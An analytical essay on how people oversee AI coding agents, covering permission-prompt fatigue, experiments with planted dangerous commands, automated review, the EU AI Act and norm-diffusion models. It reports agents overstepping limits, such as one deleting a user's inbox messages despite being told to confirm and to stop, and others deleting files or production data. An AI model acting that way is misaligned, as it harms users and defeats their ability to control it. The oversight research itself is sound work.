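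Suppose each prompt is as bad for her as losing 10 seconds, counting everything she would gain by not being interrupted, and one deletion in 300 is harmful. If a harmful deletion sets her back two hours and she has a 50% chance of catching it, a check saves her 12 seconds on average, so it is worth making. If her pleasure at working without interruptions also leads her to think that only one deletion in 600 is harmful, the check appears to save 6 seconds, and she stops checking.

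### Telling the explanations apart

In the earlier model, these explanations all depend on p, the user's estimate of the risk, or q, her chance of catching a bad action. None of them requires a change in her risk tolerance.

Usage records generally can't separate them, but experiments could, by changing one thing at a time.

| Explanation | What changes | What to vary | Result if the explanation is right |
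|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | p falls in line with the evidence | Replace the agent with an untested one | Users start checking again |
| Underweighting of rare failures | p falls too far | Tell users the true failure rate | Users check more, above all where losses are large |
| Habituation | q falls | Alter the look of the prompt but not its content | Users catch more planted bad commands |
| Complacency | q falls | Take away the user's other tasks | Users notice more failures |
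| Affect heuristic | p falls without evidence | Make the agent faster but no safer | Users rate failures as less likely |

A recent experiment is relevant to whether people check less because of learning or for another reason. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) recruited 56 people at the Politecnico di Milano, most of them computer science students. Each watched seven short videos, for a total of 392 trials. After every video, participants answered a question about the order of events, saw an AI system's answer to it and rated their trust in the system on a five-point scale. They then said whether, for a similar task in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it and verify the result, or delegate the task fully. They chose verification in 59% of trials, rejection in 29% and full delegation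 in 12%.

Trust had a much clearer effect on delegation than the number of videos a participant had seen. When a participant's trust was one point above her own average, the odds that she chose a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times as high. After adjustment for trust, the odds also rose by a factor of 1.22 with each successive video (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.45), or by a factor of 3.3 from the first video to the seventh. Trust showed no such trend. If participants had been learning that the AI was reliable, their trust should have risen too, so the increase in delegation looks more like growing comfort, habituation or tiredness.

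This result is fragile, though. Chiatti and colleagues call it exploratory and say they didn't design the study to find out why choices changed over the session. Participants only stated an intention, which had no consequences, even for the next trial. For 31 of the 56 participants, the videos came in a fixed order, so a later position also meant a particular video. When the researchers allowed for differences between videos, the odds ratio was 1.24, but the confidence interval then began at 1.00. Even in the original analysis, the lower end of the interval implies that the odds rose by only about 13% over the whole session. Another 31 people opened the study platform but didn't complete a full session, and they may have been the ones who tired of checking. Trust was also rated on a five-point scale, so participants whose trust rose by less than a point may have kept giving the same rating,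 and the statistical model would have attributed the effect of that rise to the order of the tasks.

Programmers in the study by Salerno and colleagues described several of these processes. In the survey, 31.8% said they watch an agent less closely after it has performed reliably several times, which sounds like learning. The interviewee who stopped caring about similar requests also reported paying less attention after reliable runs, so learning and habituation can coexist in one person. Another interviewee became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents, as the research on rare events would predict for someone who hears about a failure rather than experiencing it.

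Some of the decline came from pressures such as lack of time, not from the agent's record. One programmer with three hours to deliver a piece of work said they would read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked. In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skip their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. All of these are self-reports, and people may find it easier to say that an agent has earned their trust than that they have stopped paying attention.

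This distinction matters in practice because researchers have proposed permission systems that predict which requests a person would approve from her past approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated clicks on "allow" as a sign that the person wants the same decision made automatically next time. A system trained on those clicks would learn partly from approvals she gave out of fatigue.

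## Is oversight being lost, or is it changing form?

A user who stops reading permission prompts has given up one way of supervising an agent, but there are others. Salerno and colleagues cite an interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which found that developers set limits beforehand, plan the work with the agent, watch it run and review the result. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic argues that experienced users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. It considers oversight effective if a person is in a position to intervene when it matters, even without approving every action.

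An agent can become safer to use even as its user becomes less able to notice, stop or correct what it does. This happens if a second AI system catches more of the agent's mistakes than the user did.

### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic's main evidence is that auto-approval and interruptions both increase as users gain experience. This could well reflect a change in how users oversee agents. Users who approve each action can object at the prompt, so they seldom need to interrupt, while users who auto-approve can object only by interrupting.

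However, a change of method is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Suppose that the interruption rate depends only on whether a session is auto-approved. For interruptions to go from 5% to 9% of turns while auto-approval goes from 20% to 40% of sessions, users would have to interrupt 1% of turns when they approve by hand and 21% when they auto-approve. A difference that large seems implausible, so experienced users probably have other reasons to interrupt more. Anthropic suggests in a footnote that they may take on harder tasks that need more human input.

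Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting it. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In another 14%, the user had enough help to carry on alone or wanted to take the next step themselves. A count of interruptions therefore includes both impatient users who stop a hanging agent and users who stop one from damaging a project.

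Watching also comes too late for some mistakes, such as a delete command that finishes before the user has read it. It works better when a mistake builds up over many reversible steps, as when an agent spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program. Even then, watching helps only if the agent obeys the user. Ting Yan begins *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with the case of a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

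There is some evidence that teams don't make up for this by reviewing finished work more carefully. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Gao and colleagues of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before accepting. Pull requests co-written with AI went through faster, and with fewer recorded comments and reviews, than those written by people alone. The AI-assisted changes may have been simpler, so this doesn't prove that review got worse. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to test and compare before release. It expects the move from approving to monitoring to be slower, or to take a different form, in fields where checking work takes as much expertise as producing it.

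### How often do people catch a dangerous command?

If approvals caught very little, users lose little by giving them up, whether or not they watch the agent instead. In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether approvals catch dangerous actions. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of automated review, in which a second AI system allows or blocks each action.

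| | Automated review blocked | Automated review allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 13.6% of the commands, while automated review blocked 89%. Testers also tended to miss the same commands as automated review. Of the 116 that automated review allowed, testers caught 6, about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if the two sets of mistakes had been unrelated. Some commands were presumably harder for both people and the automated system to recognize as dangerous. Requiring testers' approval as well as automated review would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

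Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the rate for automated review stayed flat. Habituation would produce this decline, but so could selection. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor timed the swap at random. If it didn't, people who click without reading may have been overrepresented among testers who had answered 50 prompts.

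Habituation during the session can't be the main reason for the poor result, though, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. The setting may explain part of this. The testers weren't working on their own code or on a real project, so they had little to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Others may not have understood the command. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog.

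People do much better in some other experiments. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 unpaid volunteers each approved or denied 12 agent actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user had said an auditor should receive only summary totals, but the agent asked to send the auditor a file built from raw invoice rows. Volunteers who saw a conventional approval prompt stopped 45% of the forbidden actions. Those who saw a fuller prompt, which repeated the user's instruction and explained how earlier steps led to the requested action, stopped 76%, but they also approved slightly fewer legitimate actions (86% against 92%).

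Only 20 people used each version, and an ordinary log of the agent's steps, shown with the user's instruction, did nearly as well as the fuller prompt. But even the conventional prompt did far better than the prompts in Anthropic's experiment. The volunteers only had to review actions, half of which were bad, while Anthropic's testers had other work to finish and met a single bad command among many harmless ones, which is closer to real use. The 13.6% therefore reflects how people treat prompts in the middle of a job more than how well they can judge an agent's actions when that is their job.

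However, users took longer to decide with the fuller prompt, with a median of 33 seconds compared with 16 for the conventional one. If these medians are typical, the user spends 17 more seconds for a catch rate that is 31 percentage points higher. That is worthwhile when the expected loss from the action (p × L in the earlier model) is more than about 55 seconds. For the project folder that takes two hours to rebuild, the fuller prompt is worthwhile if at least one deletion in about 130 is harmful. This favours asking rarely and explaining more when the stakes are high.

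### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely. They may well do so, but a plan also contains more to object to. A user with an independent 3% chance of objecting to each step of a 16-step plan will reject about 39% of such plans, even if she examines each step no more closely than a prompt. Users may also reject a plan because they want something else, which has little to do with danger.

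The company also compared harm under manual approval and automated review. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to having their data used for training and analysis. A model then graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database (one that a live service depends on). Of those with automated review, 2.4% did, and the rate was also lower at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

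These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety system flagged sessions with automated review more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm could be more common under automated review overall, but Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. Users also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. However, automated review lets sessions run longer, which gives each one more opportunities to go wrong, so a per-session comparison makes automated review look worse than it is.

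Anthropic was more cautious about automated review in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). It called the system a large improvement for users who skip permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who approve every action carefully. It had tested the system on 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Employees caught some of these by refusing the action, and others were discovered only afterwards. Automated review missed nine (17%), though with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

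Anthropic has since strengthened the system, but in its August announcement it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It claims that automated review is safer than a typical user responding to permission prompts, but that claim doesn't cover careful users. Anthropic also sells the product and ran or commissioned all of these tests. Willison accepts that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't behave safely, but he notes that automated review still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation. He prefers to run agents without access to any data or tools that could do harm, which is oversight by setting limits beforehand.

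None of this evidence supports turning prompts off without replacing them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let all actions run without prompts. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that didn't reveal how the command would affect the files. These groups must overlap slightly. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. The reports can't show which practice is riskier because they don't include the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong. But a user who auto-approves everything and doesn't watch, limit or review the agent has given up oversight, not changed its form.

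### Approval, automated review and rules written in advance

Yan's study, which no company or institution sponsored, compares three permission designs. In August 2026, 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

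One group approved or denied every action. A second group had an automated reviewer that let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the participant. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approved every action | Automated review | Wrote own rules |
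|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than those asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The 14.5-point gap between rule writers and the automated-review group was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan added late recruits only to the rule-writing group, so assignment wasn't fully random, but the results were similar among earlier recruits.

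The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 133 (67%) of the 199 unrequested actions they were prompted about, compared with 40% in the group that had to review every action. In the rules group, 60% of all unrequested actions went ahead, including those that a rule settled. The higher approval rate is therefore not fully explained by stricter participants using "never" rules and leaving more permissive ones to answer the prompts. Yan's data don't show why the rules group allowed more unrequested actions.

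The automated reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Removing the routine prompts left these participants with fewer to answer than the first group, and they spent about 12 seconds on each instead of 8, but in a session this short they were no more likely to refuse the remaining ones. Anthropic's version of automated review can block an action without asking, so its performance depends much less on how the user answers prompts.

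Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have been glad of the help. But participants who wrote rules also approved 24 of 56 actions that, before the simulated day began, they had said the agent should never take. And participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, although one group blocked far fewer unrequested actions than another. Feeling in control is therefore poor evidence that a user is supervising her agent well.

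### Reasons to check that don't depend on catching errors

Even if automated review catches more dangerous actions than people do, a norm that people check an agent's work themselves could still be valuable. It keeps someone responsible for what the agent does, helps that person understand the work, and keeps them able to intervene.

A programmer who approves the deletion of a shared folder can be expected to explain her decision to her colleagues. If an automated reviewer allowed the deletion, none of them made that decision. But holding someone responsible is only fair if she could have judged the action properly. A programmer who catches one dangerous command in seven would be blamed for the other six without having much real control over them. It seems more reasonable to hold her responsible for the mode she chose and the access she gave the agent.

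Some evidence supports the argument from understanding. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Balepur and colleagues in which students who used coding agents did better on their initial task but understood the code less well. But this loss of understanding comes with delegating work in general, and reading a series of separate commands would not obviously prevent it. Salerno and colleagues also found that practitioners learn what an agent does mainly from what they can observe and review, such as its output, file changes and logs. A user could read all of these without approving anything beforehand.

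The ability to intervene is harder to preserve without regular checking. When Claude Code returns to permission prompts after repeated blocks, a user who hasn't been following the session has to take over approvals just when the agent keeps attempting actions the reviewer has flagged as dangerous. She has little idea what led to them. A supervisor who steps in only for emergencies may well know less about the work than one who answers routine prompts, even though she needs to know more.

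Personal checking also affects who decides what is too dangerous. Yan notes that an automated reviewer decides whatever the user hasn't specified. If users stop making these decisions, the company's default rules determine more of them. According to a study by Choudhuri and colleagues, cited by Salerno and colleagues, developers want clear limits on AI tools' authority and want to keep control of consequential decisions. This norm is narrower than checking everything, and it would remain if routine prompts ended.

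These reasons all depend on the person paying attention. Someone who approves commands without reading them understands the work no better than someone who never saw the prompts, and is no more prepared to intervene. These are good reasons for a person to discuss the plan, set the limits and examine the result, but weak reasons to require approval of every command.

### Should the law require approval?

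In February 2026, Anthropic advised against requiring people to approve every action an agent takes. It argued that this would create friction without necessarily improving safety, and that rules should focus on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. It relied then on the finding that experienced users interrupt more often, which is weak support. The August experiment is better evidence that frequent prompts protect people poorly, although it covers only coding.

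The European Union's AI Act is largely compatible with this advice. Article 14, which the European Commission publishes in its current wording, requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

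- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve every action. The article requires separate confirmation only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, where at least two competent people must verify a match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exceptions, for instance in law enforcement and border control.

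Article 14 still requires more than the ability to stop an agent. A user who starts an agent and goes to lunch can halt it when she returns, but she isn't monitoring it for anomalies while she's away. Automated review wouldn't be enough by itself either, because the article is about what people are able to do. An agent that blocked 89% of its own dangerous actions could still fail the requirement if nobody could follow what it was doing.

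Most people's use of agents today, however, falls outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. The National Law Review summarises the category as covering uses such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, so a programmer tidying up her own files would normally fall outside it. The rules for high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before that date. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

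When Article 14 does apply, its provision on automation bias may be its weakest part. In *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias but doesn't adequately address how a system's design and context of use cause it. The evidence on agents supports their argument. Altman gave Codex full access to his computer despite being well aware of the danger. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers stopped many more forbidden actions when the prompt gave them more information.

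## How does a common practice become a shared norm?

The EU's rules mostly don't regulate people's personal use of agents, so what counts as proper supervision in personal use depends mainly on what users expect of themselves and one another. Even a very common practice is a social norm in Bicchieri's sense only if people follow it because of what they think others do and expect. For example, nearly every British kitchen has an electric kettle, but nobody would criticise a neighbour for boiling water in a pan.

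### How a new practice spreads

The sociologist Everett Rogers gave the best-known account of adoption in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). He divided the people who eventually adopt something new into five groups by when they adopt it: innovators (the first 2.5%), early adopters (the next 13.5%), the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%) and laggards (16%). Rogers assumed that adoption dates follow a bell curve and cut the curve at whole standard deviations from the average date, so these percentages are true by definition and aren't findings.

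Everett Rogers claimed that people who adopt an innovation early differ from those who adopt it later. He described innovators, the first to adopt, as venturesome people who can absorb a loss if the new thing fails. If that is true of agents, the first users' risk tolerance is poor evidence about everyone else's. Suppose 1,000 people will eventually use an agent, and 60% of the first 160 are happy to auto-approve its actions, but only 20% of the other 840 are. A survey of the first 160 would suggest that 600 of the 1,000 will accept auto-approval, when the true number is 264 (96 + 168).

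Later users may still end up behaving like early ones, even though they are less tolerant of risk, because they get an agent that others have already tested. A cautious person who joins in the third year may auto-approve as readily as a bold person did in the first.

In 1969, the marketing researcher Frank Bass put the idea that people copy one another into an equation, which he used to predict sales of consumer durables. In a simple step-by-step version, the number of new adopters in each period is

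(a + b × N/M) × (M − N)

Here M is the number of people who will eventually adopt and N is the number who have done so already. The coefficient a is the chance that a person adopts without regard to anyone else, and b measures how strongly she responds to the share who have adopted before her. With 1,000 potential users, a = 0.02 and b = 0.4, the first five months look like this (in whole people):

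| Month | Users at the start | Chance that a non-user adopts | New users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0% | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 2.8% | 27 |
| 3 | 47 | 3.9% | 37 |
| 4 | 84 | 5.4% | 49 |
| 5 | 133 | 7.3% | 63 |

By the fifth month, imitation accounts for nearly three quarters of a non-user's chance of adopting. Growth peaks when about 475 people have adopted, then slows because few non-users remain.

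Faster growth in auto-approval doesn't prove social influence. The numbers in the table would be exactly the same if users adopted it independently and a better product each month raised their chance of adopting from 2% to 2.8% and then to 3.9%. The equation also assumes that adopters never go back, which is reasonable for a purchase like a refrigerator but not for a setting that takes a second to change.

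### When other people's opinions matter

Studies that ask people about the influence of others can be more informative than a growth curve. In *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003) questioned employees at four organisations three times over six months as they got used to new software. They defined social influence as how strongly a person believes that people important to her think she should use the system. This is close to what Bicchieri calls a normative expectation.

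None of the measures of social influence significantly predicted employees' intention to use the software when they could choose whether to use it. All of them did at first when the employer required it, but the effect was no longer significant by the third round of questions. Venkatesh and colleagues say the effect faded because people rely on others' opinions while their own are ill-informed, and experience then gives them more practical grounds for deciding.

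If agents follow the same pattern, a new employee at a firm that insists on using them should care a lot about what her manager and colleagues think, while someone trying one at home should care much less. Codex use rose rapidly among OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff during an internal campaign, which fits this pattern, although the training sessions may simply have taught them what the agent could do.

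The finding for voluntary use is easy to overstate. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that in voluntary settings other people's views change what a person believes about the technology. If a friend says that his agent has never deleted anything important, a user may lower her own estimate of the risk. She would then tell a researcher that she trusts the agent, not that she is following her friend, and the analysis would attribute her use of the agent to that trust.

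Social influence might also last longer on oversight than on use. A few weeks with an agent are enough to learn whether it saves time but, as the arithmetic on clean records showed, far too few to learn whether it does serious harm once in 10,000 actions. Even an experienced user doesn't know that, so by the same reasoning she should still be relying on others' opinions about it. Venkatesh and colleagues didn't test this, because they asked whether people intended to use a system, not how closely they would supervise it.

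### Why nearly identical groups can end up far apart

Surveys like these treat each person separately, so they can't show what happens when people are watching each other. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, starts from the observation that people differ in how many others must do something before they will do it too. He calls this number a person's threshold, the point at which she thinks the benefits of joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

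His example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, and the person with a threshold of 1 joins in. Those two are enough for the person with a threshold of 2 to join, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the riot ends with one rioter. The two crowds differ only in one person's threshold, but a newspaper would describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as law-abiding citizens watching one troublemaker.

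The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of the group whose thresholds are x or lower. If a share x has joined at one step, a share F(x) will have joined at the next, and the process stops when

F(x) = x

Granovetter also considers a group of 100 people whose thresholds form a bell curve with an average of 25. Under the formula, about four people join if the standard deviation is 12, but practically everyone joins if it is 13. The average threshold is the same in both cases, but the wider spread gives slightly more people low thresholds, and enough of them join early to bring in the others.

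Suppose the 100 people are programmers at one company, deciding whether to auto-approve an agent's actions. All of them could do so while only one programmer does at another company, even if the two companies have almost the same mix of attitudes. The difference in usage would then not mean that the first company's programmers were far more tolerant of risk. Granovetter warns against this inference, and against assuming that people who end up acting alike have come to share a norm.

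In the riot, thresholds depend on the risk of arrest rather than on approval. Joining gets safer as the crowd grows because the police can't arrest everybody. The programmers might have similar reasons to auto-approve. When 60 colleagues do it, a manager can hardly single out the 61st for blame. Their good results are also some evidence that the agent is safe, and their faster pace may make it hard for anyone still answering prompts to keep up. A programmer could start auto-approving for any of these reasons while believing that most of her colleagues think the practice is reckless.

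In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) point out that Granovetter's original article contained no empirical test and that the people in his model never make mistakes. Each person knows exactly when her threshold has been met and will wait indefinitely until then. When Macy and Evtushenko gave everyone in the model a small chance of acting too early or too late, and let people change their minds, much of the unpredictability disappeared.

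The second crowd shows why. It is stuck at one rioter because nobody has a threshold of 1. If someone with a threshold of 50 joins by mistake, there are two rioters, so both people with a threshold of 2 join as well. Even if the person who joined by mistake then goes home, three rioters remain, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 3 to join, and the riot spreads to everyone. Macy and Evtushenko find that such effects become much stronger in larger groups. A programmer who switches off the prompts for one afternoon to meet a deadline could have the same effect, so among thousands of users, the lack of someone with a particular threshold is unlikely to stop the practice from spreading for long.

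All of this assumes that people can see what others are doing. Everyone in the square can see a broken window, but a permission prompt appears on one person's screen, and her colleagues usually can't tell whether she read it. They learn about her habits from conversation, her online posts or shared settings files. Macy and Evtushenko note that a cascade can also stall because the person who would join next isn't connected to those who already have. Auto-approval could therefore be universal in one team and unknown in the next, even if both teams have the same opinion of it.

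### Does hearing about a norm change what people do?

In the best-known field experiment on this question, *A Room with a Viewpoint*, Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius (2008) put signs in the bathrooms of 190 rooms at a mid-priced American hotel. Some signs asked guests to reuse their towels to help save the environment. Others added that almost 75% of guests did so. Room attendants recorded whether each guest reused at least one towel on the first day they could, and the guests didn't know they were in a study.

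The researchers analysed 433 guests. Among those with the environmental sign, 35.1% reused a towel, compared with 44.1% of those who read about the other guests. The difference was on the edge of statistical significance. If the two groups were equal in size, the data are consistent with a true effect anywhere from about zero to 18 percentage points.

In a second experiment with 1,595 observations, Goldstein and colleagues varied the group described on the sign. Among guests who saw a sign claiming that 75% of guests in their room had reused their towels, 49.3% reused theirs. The combined rate for signs about hotel guests in general, citizens, or men and women was 42.8%, and the rate for the environmental sign was 37.2%. A separate group of people had said that being a guest in a particular room meant less to them than being a citizen or a man or woman, so the same-room sign didn't work by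 appealing to a group that guests cared about.

For agents, this would suggest that "people on your team auto-approve" has more influence than "most users auto-approve", but the towel results have not replicated well. In *A Room with a Viewpoint Revisited*, Bohner and Schlüter (2014) repeated the experiment in Germany. Among 724 observations at their first hotel, 81.9% of guests who read about other guests reused a towel, compared with 83.7% of those who read the ordinary environmental message. Reuse was lower with the message about guests in the same room (78.0%) than with the one about hotel guests in general (85.6%).

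The German guests may have had little room for improvement. More than 80% of them reused their towels anyway, so a sign that put reuse at 75% couldn't be expected to achieve much, although people the researchers asked beforehand had guessed that only 46% of guests did so. Bohner and Schlüter also review earlier attempts, which had mixed results. At an American resort, Schultz and colleagues found that a message about what other guests did had no effect by itself, despite almost 400 observations per condition. It worked only when they added a statement that guests considered saving energy important, which told readers what other people approve of as well as what they do.

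One analysis pooled the towel studies and found the data about 36 times more likely if the messages work than if they don't. Replication Index's *Bayesian Meta-Analysis* (2016) summarises a rebuttal by Carlsson and colleagues, who argue that this figure was inflated, partly because the analysis assumed that the effect was the same size in every hotel. By their calculation, the studies give "at best weak evidence" that the messages work. The littering experiments are better evidence that people respond to what others do, but a single sentence about other users is unlikely to greatly change how people supervise agents.

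A minority practice may have more influence if people hear that it is growing. In *Dynamic Norms Promote Sustainable Behavior* (2017), Gregg Sparkman and Gregory Walton gave customers queuing at a university café one of several texts to read before they ordered lunch. One said that 30% of Americans make an effort to limit how much meat they eat. Another said that 30% had started to make that effort over the previous five years. Of the customers who read the first text, 17% ordered a meatless lunch, compared with 34% of those who read the second and 21% of a comparison group that read about something else.

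The percentage was the same in both texts, so the readers seem to have reacted to the direction of change. Perhaps they expected the practice to become normal, or took other people's effort as a sign that it was worthwhile. *Hotels re-explored* cites a similar result from another café, where a message about a changing norm led customers to choose reusable cups over disposable ones. Both experiments concern small, almost risk-free purchases that many people already admire. It is unclear whether the message "more and more programmers let their agents run unattended" would have a similar effect, and some readers might take it as a warning.

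### Is there a tipping point?

Damon Centola and colleagues showed that a committed minority can overturn an established convention in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018). They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups. In each round, group members met in pairs, each suggested a name for something in a picture, and they earned money if their names matched. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who were secretly working for them and who always used a different name.

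Most of the group switched to the new name when these activists made up about a quarter of it or more, but almost everyone else kept the old name when the activists' share was smaller.

According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions in June 2026 started with permission checks bypassed. This doesn't show that auto-approval has reached the tipping point, partly because a few heavy users could account for many of those sessions. More importantly, the experiment paid people to use the same name as their partners, and it didn't matter to them which name won. A programmer gains nothing just from having the same permission settings as a colleague, and she may have strong views about which setting is better.

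Centola's activists also never wavered or explained themselves, whereas someone who auto-approves an agent's actions may return to manual approval after one bad deletion. The 25% figure is specific to that game and its rewards. But the experiment makes it more plausible that a norm can change suddenly after a long period of apparent stability, as Granovetter's model also implies.

The comparison is closer where a team has to coordinate. Suppose colleagues must agree on whether a person reviews an agent's changes before they go into shared code. Someone who insists on reviewing everything slows the others down, while reviewing nothing exposes them to the risk of unchecked changes. Each member therefore has a reason to do what the rest do, and a determined minority could shift the whole team.

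### When everyone thinks they are the only one

A common practice can also persist even though most people privately dislike it, because they keep quiet and go along with it, and each takes the others' silence for approval. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

The standard example is student drinking. In *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993), Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton students how comfortable they were with drinking habits on campus, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. On average, students believed that others were more comfortable than they were, which can't be true of the students as a whole. Over a term, the men's attitudes moved towards the norm they had wrongly perceived, while the women's did not. A false belief about what most people think may therefore become partly true as people adjust their attitudes to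 match it.

A team of ten programmers might let their agents delete shared folders without review even though eight of them would prefer that someone checked first. Each of the eight hears no complaints and concludes that all nine colleagues are content, when seven of them agree with her. Both of Bicchieri's expectations are present, since each programmer thinks that the others skip the check and see no need for it. If the programmers go along because of those beliefs, the team has a norm that most of its members oppose.

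Such a norm can last a long time or collapse quickly. Macy and Evtushenko describe an extreme case in which every member of a group would act as soon as one other person did, but nobody will go first. If the eight objectors are like that, they will stay silent indefinitely. But if one of them mentions at lunch that unreviewed deletions make her nervous, the other seven may speak up at once. The team would appear to an outsider to have changed its mind about risk, when its members had only learned that others shared their objections.

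People may also make the opposite error, checking less in private while believing that everyone else is still careful. The survey by Salerno and colleagues gives a hint of how this might happen. Of the 107 respondents, 70.1% said that they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said that they read the requests carefully, so at least 24 people claimed the first and not the second. They may have meant another kind of attention, such as checking only which file the agent wants to change. But if people describe themselves to coworkers as they did to the researchers, the coworkers will overestimate how much checking goes on.

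Code review shows a similar gap. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall. Their stated intentions also differed from what they did. A team that relies on its members' accounts of their reviews could still believe its oversight is careful long after it has stopped being so.

### What is known about users of agents

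Widespread use of a practice creates at most an empirical expectation, which is a belief about what others do, and only if people hear that the practice is common and believe it. Perhaps few users know how common auto-approval is.

People can also have an empirical expectation without a normative one. Sam Altman assumed that other users were giving Codex full access to their computers, as he had, but nothing in his account suggests that he thought people ought to do it or that others expected it of him.

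A team may stop expecting its members to check an agent's commands without expecting them to stop checking. In that case, a careful programmer can go on answering every prompt and nobody minds. If the team does come to expect members not to check, her colleagues will object when her caution holds up a release. Usage figures could look the same in both cases.

There is little direct evidence that colleagues influence permission settings. Salerno et al. report no measure of what people think their colleagues do or approve of, though a few answers bear on it indirectly. For example, 57.0% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission when they trusted a tool or its maker because of experience or reputation. Only reputation comes from other people, and the question didn't separate it from experience.

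Workplaces seem to make a difference. In the survey, 30.8% said they are more careful with permission requests at work than on personal projects, as did three of the 18 people interviewed. Survey respondents chose from a list of things that make them more careful, so those who didn't choose this one didn't necessarily disagree. A norm among colleagues could explain the greater care, but so could an employer's rule, or the fact that deleting a customer database does more harm than deleting a hobby project. In the earlier model, that greater harm is a larger loss L, which could make people more careful at work even if their tolerance and everyone's expectations were the same in both settings.

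Some employers set limits themselves. One interviewee described directories that agents at his workplace can't access and commands they can't use, and others said they trust an agent more because of the controlled environment or safeguards their employer provides. These limits are formal rules or technical barriers, and people comply with them regardless of what they think of one another. They can even weaken a norm of personal checking, because a programmer who knows the agent can't reach the production database has less reason to watch it, or to object when a colleague doesn't watch it.

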